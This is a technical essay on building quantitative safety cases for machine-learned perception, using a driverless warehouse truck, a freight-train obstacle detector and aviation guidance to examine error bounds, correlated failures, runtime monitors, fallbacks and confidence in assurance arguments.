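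The term for run-time warnings is not exactly a bound. The run-time check works only within the operating scope, so the share of cases it catches is (miss rate) × (detection rate) × (1 − out-of-scope share). Kläs and colleagues leave out the last factor and so subtract slightly too much. In their example the excess is about 0.3 in a million, against a target of 2,000 in a million, which makes no practical difference. It is still worth correcting in a safety case, because an assessor who finds it will check everything else more carefully.

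The confidence level is a bigger problem. The miss rate and the detection rate are each bounded at 99.99% confidence, so each bound has a one in 10,000 chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false can be as high as two in 10,000, which leaves 99.98% confidence in the two together. Computing each bound at 99.995% fixes this. The out-of-scope share and the reliability of the GPS check come partly from experts, and Kläs and colleagues ask only that such estimates be pessimistic enough for the stated level. It's hard to see how anyone could show that an expert's upper limit is wrong only once in 10,000 times.

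The manufacturer can avoid part of the problem by directly counting the misses that come without a warning. In the example, the check flags 85 of about 200 misses, leaving 115. A count of 115 in 100,000 gives an upper bound of about 0.16% at 99.99% confidence, while multiplying separate bounds for the misses and the check gives about 0.18%. When the GPS check is included and the labels are assumed to be perfect, the bound from the direct count just meets the 0.2% target and the product just fails, although both use the same test.

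A bound with a confidence level also isn't a probability of failure. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* allows for the chance that the true values lie outside the confidence intervals, and notes that treating the confidence level as the probability that the bound holds requires a Bayesian prior. The most cautious allowance assumes that the component always fails if the bound is false. For the stop signs, this adds 0.01 percentage points to 0.2%. For the truck, a bound of one in a million at the 95% level would become about 5%. An assessor who wants a single probability for the truck therefore needs some prior evidence about how bad the model could be.

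### When one wrong image is not enough

In the example so far, one wrong "clear" is enough to send the truck towards a person. Many systems combine several images, so a single error does no harm. Salay and colleagues define harmful errors as patterns over time, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of the images in a sequence.

Suppose the model misses 1% of people in a single image, and the truck drives only if the model classifies three images in a row as clear. If the three errors are independent, the truck misses one person in a million. If every miss has a cause that lasts through all three images, such as grey overalls against a grey wall, the truck still misses 1% of people. If 99% of the single-image misses are momentary and 1% have a lasting cause, the truck misses about one person in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate for independent errors. Nearly all of the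 truck's misses then have the lasting cause.

Salay and colleagues make the same distinction for a car that misjudges an oncoming vehicle's speed. Errors from rain may be independent from one image to the next, while errors from the vehicle's reflective paint will recur in every image. They therefore use a different formula for each condition to extend the analysis from single images to sequences.

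Repeated images can also raise the miss rate. If the truck starts moving as soon as any one of the three images is "clear", and errors are independent, the miss rate rises from 1% to almost 3%. Requiring all three to be "clear" is safer but causes more unnecessary stops. If 10% of the images of an empty floor score too low, independently of one another, this rule stops the truck in 27% of decisions when the floor is empty.

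The basic formula holds even if errors in different decisions aren't independent, because the expected number of errors in an hour is the sum of the chances of error in each decision. But if the model overlooks the same person in five decisions in a row, the formula counts five hazards instead of one long one, so it overstates how often hazards begin.

### Bounding a whole run

Park and colleagues avoid the question of how errors in successive images depend on one another by bounding the risk of a complete run of their simulated robot, which brakes when a network flags danger. The proof has three steps:

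1. If a run becomes unsafe, there is a first moment at which the robot can no longer stop safely, and the network must have failed to flag it.
2. The network must also have let the robot continue at every earlier moment. Ignoring this condition can only make the estimate higher.
3. Until the network stops it, the guarded robot drives exactly like an unguarded one. It therefore reaches such a first moment no more often than the unguarded robot does.

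Together these give

P(unsafe run) ≤ P(an unguarded run reaches such a moment) × P(the network doesn't flag that moment).

Park and colleagues put a Clopper–Pearson bound on each factor and give each bound half of the permitted chance of error, so the two bounds together have the stated confidence level. In their tests, the unguarded robot was unsafe in about 70% of runs. Before any statistical margin, the network could therefore miss about 14% of the critical moments if unsafe runs must stay below 10%, and about 4% if they must stay below 3%.

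The same data are used to choose the limit at which the robot brakes and to compute the bound. This usually requires a correction, but not here, because raising the limit can never reduce the number of missed moments. If any unacceptably high limit passes by luck, the lowest unacceptable limit passes too, so it is enough to bound the probability that this one limit passes.

Suppose the truck makes ten trips an hour and a person gets in its path on one trip in ten. The target allows one hazard per ten million trips, so the camera and scanner together may miss one in a million of these first dangerous moments. This is the same requirement as before, one in 10,000 for the camera times one in 100 for the scanner. The method removes an assumption, but an error-free test would still need 3 million such moments.

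The proof also has conditions that the truck violates. Each run has to start in a safe state, so each restart after a stop counts as a new run and needs its own check of the starting position. The proof also assumes that braking in time is safe.

### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) derives an hourly hazard rate for a learned component. The component is used on a freight train that runs without a driver or other staff at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle, and the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, in line with SIL 3.

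The basic unit is a module with two cameras. A neural network interprets the images from one camera, and conventional image-processing software without learning interprets those from the other. The module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. The assessment has five steps:

1. Draw a fault tree for one module, to list everything that could make it miss an obstacle.
2. Test each channel for kinds of obstacle that it systematically overlooks.
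3. Test whether the two channels fail independently.
4. Build a probabilistic model of the module, including faults in cameras, communication and voting, and compute how often it misses an obstacle.
5. Combine three such modules, and brake the train unless all three agree.

No published detector that they know of misses less than 2% of obstacles, so they use 4% for each channel. If the channels fail independently, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. Faults in the other parts hardly matter, partly because Gleirscher and colleagues assume that ordinary software developed to SIL 4 contains no dangerous faults. All three modules then miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.0016³. With two obstacles or episodes of degraded images a day, the hazard rate is

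(2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

about 300 times better than the target. (For a single module, they print a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour where the same inputs give about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, but this doesn't affect the result for three modules.)

Nearly all of this comes from multiplying six small numbers. Under the same assumptions, channels that each missed one obstacle in ten would still meet the target, at 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But if one obstacle in 1,000 is a kind that all six channels miss, perhaps a dark tree trunk at dusk, the hazard rate is at least 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the target. To meet the target, the channels can share a blind spot for at most about one obstacle in 830,000. Showing this would take an error-free test on 2.5 million independent obstacle images.

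Gleirscher and colleagues test for independence within a module. For each image, they find the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, then use a statistical test to check whether the two sets are related. This is a weak test of the property they need. Two channels that both work well should rely on the pixels showing the obstacle, so their pixels should be related even if their errors aren't. Channels can also rely on different pixels and both miss a small, dim obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues infer independence between the three modules from their different training and software. Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs gives reason to doubt that inference.

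Their search for overlooked kinds of obstacle has a similar limit. They sort the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes, draw random obstacle images until every class has come up, and then calculate how many more draws would probably reveal an unknown class. They propose this because simple error counting needs too many images, but if the unknown class makes up one obstacle in a million, it still takes 3 million random draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it once.

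Gleirscher and colleagues consider fog, snow and sandstorms, which can blind all the cameras at once. They expect a camera to detect when successive images are blank or show only noise, and the train then makes an emergency stop. Thin fog that leaves the rails visible but hides a person further along would not trigger the stop. They acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 allows credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults, so they rely on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

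### Fog in the warehouse

If fog from a loading door blinds the scanner, the truck's factor of 0.01 becomes 1. At the original threshold, the limit then rises from 0.0009 hazards per hour to 0.09, or about one every 11 hours.

The next table assumes that one person per hour is in the truck's path and that, in thick fog, the camera misses half of these people while still giving high scores. Under these assumptions, even a truck that otherwise just meets its target falls far short of it.

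| Conditions | Camera's miss rate | Scanner's miss rate | Hazards per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Fog blinds the scanner only | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Fog blinds both | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If both sensors are blind for one operating hour in 1,000, the average rate is about 0.0005 per hour, 500 times the target. To meet the target, a truck that ran all year could spend only about one minute in such fog.

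Smaller overlaps also matter. Suppose that ten of every 100 people missed by the camera are half hidden behind pallets, and that the scanner misses half of those ten and 1% of the other 90. It then misses about 5.9 of the 100, so the hazard rate is almost six times what a 1% miss rate would give. Testing the scanner on people in general would not show this higher miss rate, because few of them are half hidden.

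Salay and colleagues suggest estimating the last factor by simulating random situations, inserting detector errors and counting the crashes. For the truck, this measures how well the scanner detects people when the camera fails at random, which is the easy case. The manufacturer needs to test the scanner on people the camera actually missed. To show with 95% confidence that the factor is at most 0.01, it would need about 300 of these people, and the scanner would have to detect them all. A camera that misses one person in 10,000 produces 300 misses in 3 million encounters. Lowering the threshold would produce more misses, but a person missed with a score of 0.9 may be easier for the scanner to detect than one missed with a score of 0.999.

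If one decision in 100 involves a person, 3 million encounters take 300 million decisions, as many as in the test that credit for the scanner was supposed to shorten. The manufacturer can test with less data only by defending an assumption about why the two sensors fail for different reasons.

### Whether stopping is safe

The basic formula treats the fallback as hazard-free, but the truck can create a hazard by stopping in front of a manually driven forklift or dropping its load.

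Car makers already treat braking as a possible hazard, because if a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, the car behind may hit it or passengers may fall. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of automatic emergency braking from ISO 21448, a standard on the hazards of vehicles that work as designed. The example limits false braking to the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, calculated from the total distance driven and the number of such collisions. This is cautious, because most false braking doesn't end in a collision. Betschinske and colleagues also require a separate validation for each hazardous behaviour, so evidence that a car rarely misses obstacles doesn't help to show that it rarely brakes for nothing.

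The truck's formula needs another term:

hazard rate = (hazards from wrong accepted answers) + *D* × (1 − *a*) × (share of stops that create a hazard).

At a threshold of 0.999, the truck stops ten times an hour. If one stop in ten million creates a hazard, the stops alone use up the whole target of one hazard per million hours. At 0.999999, wrong accepted answers add only 0.35 hazards per million hours under perfect calibration, but the truck stops 65 times an hour, which adds 6.5. The total is nearly seven times the target, even though the camera's errors are rarer. Demonstrating a rate of one hazard in ten million stops would take 30 million stops without a hazard.

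The freight-train assessment doesn't count emergency stops on an empty track either, because its probabilistic model includes only demands where an obstacle is present or the images are degraded. Six channels that can each stop the train will cause more of these stops than one channel would.

A fallback can be safer if it keeps the machine moving. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) considers a vehicle that follows another at a short distance. A learned model estimates how well the road grips the leading vehicle's tyres. An estimate is dangerous only if it is too low, because the leader can then brake harder than expected and the follower will be too close. If the estimate is too uncertain, the system instead uses the highest grip that the leader could have in the intended conditions.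 The follower then keeps a longer distance, which reduces efficiency somewhat but requires no sudden manoeuvre.

Groß and colleagues also let the acceptable uncertainty depend on the situation, since a collision at very low speed does less harm. The truck could slow to a crawl instead of stopping if the scanner alone can then stop it in time. This fallback still depends on a scanner that works in fog. They also cite an ISO 26262 warning against dividing situations so finely that the safety level required for each drops inappropriately. A manufacturer that sets a separate threshold for every speed and aisle could make each risk look negligible, although a person in the aisle faces the combined risk.

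## How assessors and regulators have challenged such claims

A manufacturer needs an assessor, regulator or customer to accept the hazard rate derived in its safety case. Some of their objections concern a single premise, such as calibration. Others concern treating a carefully argued claim as certain, because allowing for doubt about the claim can change the final rate by several orders of magnitude.

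### Why a threshold makes a poor requirement

The argument templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote at Adelard, a London safety consultancy, rule out contract requirements such as "the system shall act only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.9". A customer for an autonomous system might like such a requirement because anyone can check that the software contains this number.

Two scoring methods in Henne and colleagues' experiment did about equally well, but at different thresholds. The network that estimates its own reliability usually gave lower scores and needed a threshold of 0.7, while the averaged networks needed 0.9. If a contract required 0.9 for both, the self-estimating network would reject many right answers for little gain. If it required 0.7, the averaged networks would act on errors that a higher threshold would have stopped.

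Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the customer set a maximum for the remaining error rate and a minimum for the remaining accuracy rate, so that a system can't pass by rejecting everything. On photographs of German traffic signs, some methods correctly classified and accepted more than 80% of the images, while they misclassified and accepted fewer than 0.1%. They conclude that such requirements may be feasible, though they expect that a real system would have to do significantly better. With a remaining error rate of 0.1%, the truck would create up to 0.001 hazards per hour, 1,000 times its target.

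Recalibrating the two networks could make a confidence of 0.9 mean the same in both, but the developer would have to demonstrate calibration again for every retrained network. That takes at least as many test cases as measuring the error rate, so the customer may as well ask for the error rate.

Assessors can also use the templates to record their doubts. A *defeater* is a reason why a claim might not hold. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence for the opposite, such as a log in which the truck's scores were too high at night. An *undercutting* defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim, for example because all the test images came from another warehouse. The manufacturer has to answer each defeater with further evidence or a narrower claim. Bloomfield and colleagues allow a numerical discount where some doubt remains, but they call the arithmetic for it "very much a research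 topic".

### What Europe's aviation agency asks of a score

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied similar questions with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software, using a camera system that detects other aircraft as the example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021. Agency and company staff wrote the report together and state that it is not binding advice. It therefore shows what a regulator's experts consider necessary, but an applicant can't cite it as a rule.

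They call it tempting to read a network's scores as probabilities. Because complex networks are often miscalibrated, they want developers always to analyse calibration carefully. (Their formal definition counts an answer as right only if the true class scores above 0.5. In their own example with three classes, a right answer that scored 0.4 would count as wrong, so the definition works only for systems with a threshold above 0.5, like the truck.)

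Calibration matters most to assessors and regulators when another program combines the model's scores. A *tracker*, for example, follows an object through successive images and merges the detections into one path. If the tracker multiplies the odds from each image and the model overstates each of these odds by a factor of two, the tracker overstates the combined odds by a factor of 32 after five images.

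Trackers also rely on assumptions about errors over time, usually that they average out to zero, that their spread is known, and that an error in one image doesn't make an error in the next more likely. A test on separate images shows only that errors are small on average. Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated failures, which changing a single pixel might fix, from failures in regions where the model had little training data. In those regions, errors come in sequences and the tracker's assumptions fail. They ask developers to measure average errors separately for different parts of the operating space, then correct the training data or handle the weak regions another way.

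They also state explicitly that training, test and operational data must all be independent draws from the same operating space. Developers can check this by listing parameters, such as altitude, time of day, brightness and contrast, and comparing their distributions with the expected ones. The list can omit something important, so they also propose programs that learn to compress each image to a few numbers. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image consists of 786,432 numbers, too many for most statistical tests of a distribution.

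Either check can refute the premise but not confirm it. If the compressed data don't match the expected distribution, the images don't either, but a match in the compressed data doesn't prove that the images match. Cima and colleagues also warn that brightening a dark image with software doesn't make it equivalent to a bright one, because the result may contain less information.

A network can also rely on the wrong features even when its data look adequate. In one of Daedalean's demonstrations, a network misclassified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped part. Cima and colleagues suggest supplementing the data checks with methods that show which parts of an image influenced an answer, to look for such errors.

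They also want a careful analysis of how likely unusual data is to get past the monitor. Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to justify this rate for advanced monitors.

### How severe an unnoticed failure is

Cima and colleagues also grade what happens if the system stops giving traffic alerts, both for an aircraft whose pilot receives the alerts as advice and for one that flies itself.

| Failure | Pilot receives advice | Fully autonomous aircraft |
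|---|---|---|
| Reported, no other aircraft is a threat | Minor | Minor |
| Reported, another aircraft is a threat | Minor | Hazardous |
| Unreported, no other aircraft is a threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Unreported, another aircraft is a threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

A confidence threshold turns some unreported failures into reported ones, which lowers their severity. Cima and colleagues treat a reported failure as minor whenever a pilot is on board, because they assume that an alerted crew will look out for traffic. Neither the autonomous aircraft nor the truck has anyone on board to take over. The truck can stop, but the aircraft can't, so a reported failure is still hazardous if another aircraft is close.

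For confidentiality, the published version leaves out the fault tree analysis and the assignment of assurance levels. Outsiders therefore can't check how the agency and the company would have derived a failure rate for the aircraft from a network's error rate.

### Monitors and fallbacks as a substitute for assurance

Some engineers want to avoid the debate about the network by treating it as a black box and basing the safety argument on a simple monitor, which hands control to a simple fallback when something looks wrong. The American standard ASTM F3269-17 describes such a design for unmanned aircraft, but EASA does not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance. The truck's manufacturer would make a similar argument if it said the camera model's quality doesn't matter because the threshold and the scanner stop the truck in time.

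Cima and colleagues discuss a published example in which a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre line of a runway. A monitor can stop the aircraft if GPS shows it too far off the line, if conventional image processing disagrees with the network, or if the images look unlike the training data. They accept that this can be a valid solution where it is possible, but doubt that it is often possible.

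The fallback may not be safe, since a stationary aircraft on a runway is itself a danger. Recognising danger may also take a monitor as complex as the network and just as hard to certify. In that case, they argue, engineers would do better to put the complexity into the main system. Switching between the main system and the fallback can add behaviour that is difficult to analyse. A footnote traces the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to the failure of a design of this kind. Even a perfect monitor would guarantee only that it detects failures, however frequent, and not that the system does its job.

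They conclude that the network, the tracker and the monitor for unusual data should together have a high assurance level, and that developers can't lower this level by adding a fallback. They leave open whether later work could justify some credit for a fallback. This is stricter than the truck's safety argument, which relies on a factor of 100 from the scanner.

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* turns some of this work into objectives for applicants. It covers systems that assist a human (Level 1) and systems that work in a team with one (Level 2), and leaves "advanced automation" (Level 3) to a later document. A machine that acts on its own above a threshold seems to belong to Level 3. EASA says the objectives are neither definitive nor detailed guidance, though it can apply them to individual certification projects. It has also noticed that high safety standards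 are pushing some applicants back towards systems built on explicit knowledge instead of learning.

### The reactor software at Sizewell B

When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, regulators had to decide whether to accept a numerical claim about software. The last step of the truck's argument requires the same decision, although the Sizewell B software contained no learned component. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts the dispute.

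The plant's safety case required the software-based protection system to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Industry experts couldn't agree that the evidence, including the quality of the development process and an analysis of the program, supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole safety case found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough if a stronger claim were made for the plant's simpler, hardware-based backup system. The regulators accepted this figure. Extensive testing with realistic demands supported it at a high confidence level, but only after they had licensed the reactor.

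The proponents responded by claiming less and changing the argument around the software. Bishop and colleagues were still dissatisfied, because nobody had said how confident the assessors were in the figure of one failure in 1,000, how confident they needed to be, or what to do about the remaining doubt. If "sufficiently confident" means 99%, the calculation still has to account for the other 1%.

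Bishop and colleagues point out that IEC 61508 attaches failure rates to its safety integrity levels without specifying how confident anyone should be that a system achieves them. A British defence standard described confidence only qualitatively, as high, medium or low. British law already expected operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. After Sizewell, members of a government study group suggested that operators should also be "as confident as reasonably practicable" that they had done so. By 2011, nobody had adopted this principle.

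### When the claim itself may be wrong

In the Sizewell discussions, some people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident in a failure rate of one per 10,000 demands, they could claim one per 1,000 and treat it as certain. A short calculation shows when this is justified.

Suppose an assessor has a confidence of 1 − *x* that the failure probability is at most *y*, and knows nothing else. In the worst case, the probability is exactly *y* if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The chance that the next demand fails is then at most

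(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

For a claim of one failure in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the worst-case probability of failure is 0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005, or about 0.051, nearly all of it from the 5% doubt. At 99% confidence, a claim of one failure in 100,000 supports only about one in 100. To treat one in 1,000 as certain, an assessor would need at least 99.9% confidence in a stronger claim. Bishop and colleagues call the conservatism of this approach very unforgiving until there is extensive evidence of failure-free operation.

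Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, relax the harshest assumption. If the assessor is sure that the failure probability could not exceed some limit *z* even if the claim is false, the bound becomes (1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × *z*. Their example has a claimed failure probability of one in a billion (*y*), 99% confidence (*x* = 0.01) and a limit of one in 1,000 (*z*). The bound is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure.

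The truck has a natural limit of this kind. Even if its camera model always reported "clear" with a top score, it would be wrong only when a person was in the path, which happens once an hour, and the scanner would catch 99 of every 100 such errors. The worst hazard rate is therefore 0.01 per hour, if the manufacturer is right about how often people are in the path and how many errors the scanner catches. The next table shows the bound if the manufacturer claims one hazard per million hours.

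| Assurance confidence in the claim | Hazards per hour at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0005 |
| 99% | 0.0001 |
| 99.9% | 0.000011 |
| 99.99% | 0.000002 |

At 95% confidence, the bound is 500 times the claim. If the manufacturer strengthened the claim to one hazard per ten million hours at the same confidence, the bound would still be 0.0005. A weaker claim of one hazard per 10,000 hours, held with 99.9% confidence, would lower the bound to 0.00011, less than a quarter of the bound for the original claim at 95%. This supports the Sizewell reviewers' choice, as long as the weaker claim deserves the higher confidence.

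Bishop and colleagues also recommend arguments with fallback claims. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident in the truck's main claim and, if that is false, 90% confident that the hazard rate is at most one in 10,000 hours. The fallback claim lowers the bound from 0.0005 to about 0.000055. The evidence for the fallback claim must remain valid despite whatever made the main claim false. If the manufacturer supports the main claim by calibration and the fallback claim by counting errors in the same images, unrepresentative images would undermine both.

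Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where a thorough assessment turned out badly wrong. In a workshop talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) described the analyses behind claims of extremely improbable accidents as "so often wrong" and stressed that he was not talking about human wickedness.

### What operation without errors adds

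The bound falls as the system operates without failures. After *n* demands without one, a very high failure rate is no longer believable, because a failure would have appeared. A very low rate would do little harm. The most troublesome possibility is a rate of about 1 ÷ *n*, and the bound on the chance of failure at the next demand becomes roughly

*y* + *x* ÷ ((1 − *x*) × 2.72 × *n*).

In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor has 80% confidence in a claim of one failure in 100,000 demands. After 1,000 demands without an accident, the assessor can believe a bound of about one failure in 10,000 demands, which matches the formula.

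For the truck, *y* is one accepted error per million decisions and *x* is 0.05. After 19,000 decisions without an accepted error, or about eight days of continuous driving, the bound falls to twice the claim. This takes far fewer than the 2.7 million accepted answers that a direct test needs, because the assessor was already 95% confident. The eight days only rule out the high error rates that made the remaining 5% of doubt add so much to the bound. They may not make the assessor any more confident in the claim itself, since an error rate of two or three per million would very probably also have produced no errors in that time.

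Somebody also has to notice the errors. The truck's scanner would record most of them, but operators may never hear about near misses with other machines. The formula also assumes that one demand doesn't influence the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that an assessor who doubts this can include the doubt in the calculation and still get a conservative bound from a test without failures.

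Bishop and colleagues note that industry already introduces new systems in small numbers and monitors them. They complain that the official figures leave out the doubt that justifies these precautions.

### Combining confidence across premises

All of these bounds depend on *x*, the doubt about the whole argument. The truck's argument has five premises, and an assessor may have some doubt about each. The simplest cautious rule is to add these doubts. If the assessor is 90% confident in every premise, the total doubt is 50%, which leaves 50% confidence in the conclusion. If the premises are independent, the assessor can multiply the confidences instead, which gives 59% confidence. Under either rule, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99% confidence in each premise.

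Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found the same effect in an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable risk of helping people carry out cyberattacks. They examined a small part of the argument with seven components, all of which had to hold. An assessor needed 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion, whether adding the doubts or multiplying the confidences. They expect such levels to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about future events, and harder still for a complete safety case. They add that the result applies to independent claims that are all necessary, and that an argument with several separate lines of support might do better.

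One claim in their example was that the developer could take a dangerous model offline within a week of a new kind of attack. This required detecting the attack within a day, revising the safety case within five more days, and then removing the model within one more. The estimated confidences in these three steps were 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying them gives about 22% confidence in the claim, while adding the doubts gives more than 100%, which leaves no confidence.

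Many practitioners distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite a study that interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, and one had a positive view. Some doubted that a single figure could reliably summarize a body of qualitative evidence. An earlier review by Graydon and Holloway found that the proposed quantitative methods sometimes give implausible results, and that their inventors mostly illustrated them with examples instead of testing them.

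### The reply from Bloomfield and Rushby

The two rules came from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues applied. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby treat probability as one of four perspectives on confidence, alongside logical soundness, examination by critics and the risks that remain. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either rule for general use. Both rules give very low confidence in the main claim of any large argument, and the results hardly depend on the argument's content.

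In the new method, assessors first decide whether the argument is logically sound and withstands criticism. They then assign each claim a probability that expresses how strongly they believe it. The rule for combining these probabilities depends on why the argument has several parts. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the choice of rule with three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the three claims relate | Rule | Combined confidence |
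|---|---|---|
| All necessary, relation unknown | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| All necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, judging each claim as if the earlier ones were true | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average, weighted by the size of the part | 0.87 |
| Same ground covered three times | Take the highest | 0.90 |
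| Independent support for one conclusion | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

The third row uses slightly higher confidences for the later claims, 0.89 and 0.95, because each claim is easier to believe if the earlier ones are true. The doubt in the last row is 150 times smaller than in the first, so the choice of rule can matter more than the numbers put into it.

An assessor can't choose the most convenient row. In the example of the dangerous AI model, each step builds on the one before, and Bloomfield and Rushby get the same 22% as Barrett and colleagues. The truck's premises are also all necessary, so with the new method the manufacturer still needs about 99% confidence in each one.

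Multiplying doubts would help if the manufacturer had two separate arguments for the same error rate. With 90% confidence in a calibration argument and 90% in a direct count, the combined confidence would be 99% if the doubts were independent. But if both arguments use the same images and the main doubt is whether those images resemble the warehouse, the second adds almost nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby account for this by multiplying the combined confidence by the confidence that the arguments are different enough. In their example, 95% confidence from testing and 90% from an automatic analysis of the program combine to 99.5%. With 90% confidence that the two are different enough, this falls to 89.5%. That is less than the 95% from testing alone, so an assessor who followed this arithmetic would do better to ignore the program analysis.

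They also work through an example with an unreliable test. Before the test, the program has about a 98.5% chance of being correct. The procedure that judges the results may be faulty, so an incorrect program still passes 33% of the time, and a pass raises confidence only to 99.5%. Checking first that the specification is suitable for testing lowers an incorrect program's chance of passing to 13%, and a pass then raises confidence to 99.85%. They admit that these figures are "plucked from the air", but the same problem applies to the truck, whose camera model can pass a test because the labels are wrong.

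According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if the main claim is a rate, as it is for the truck, the rate belongs inside the argument, and each step should justify its part of the calculation. They allow doubt about whether the steps are right to be assessed separately, outside the argument.

The new method does not provide the *x* that the worst-case bound needs. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend their numbers mainly for comparing arguments and for deciding where more evidence would be worth gathering. Bishop and colleagues need an absolute figure, because reducing the doubt from 5% to 1% lowers the truck's bound by a factor of five. They suggest that companies and regulators estimate *x* and the worst case by studying how often past safety claims proved wrong, and how badly.
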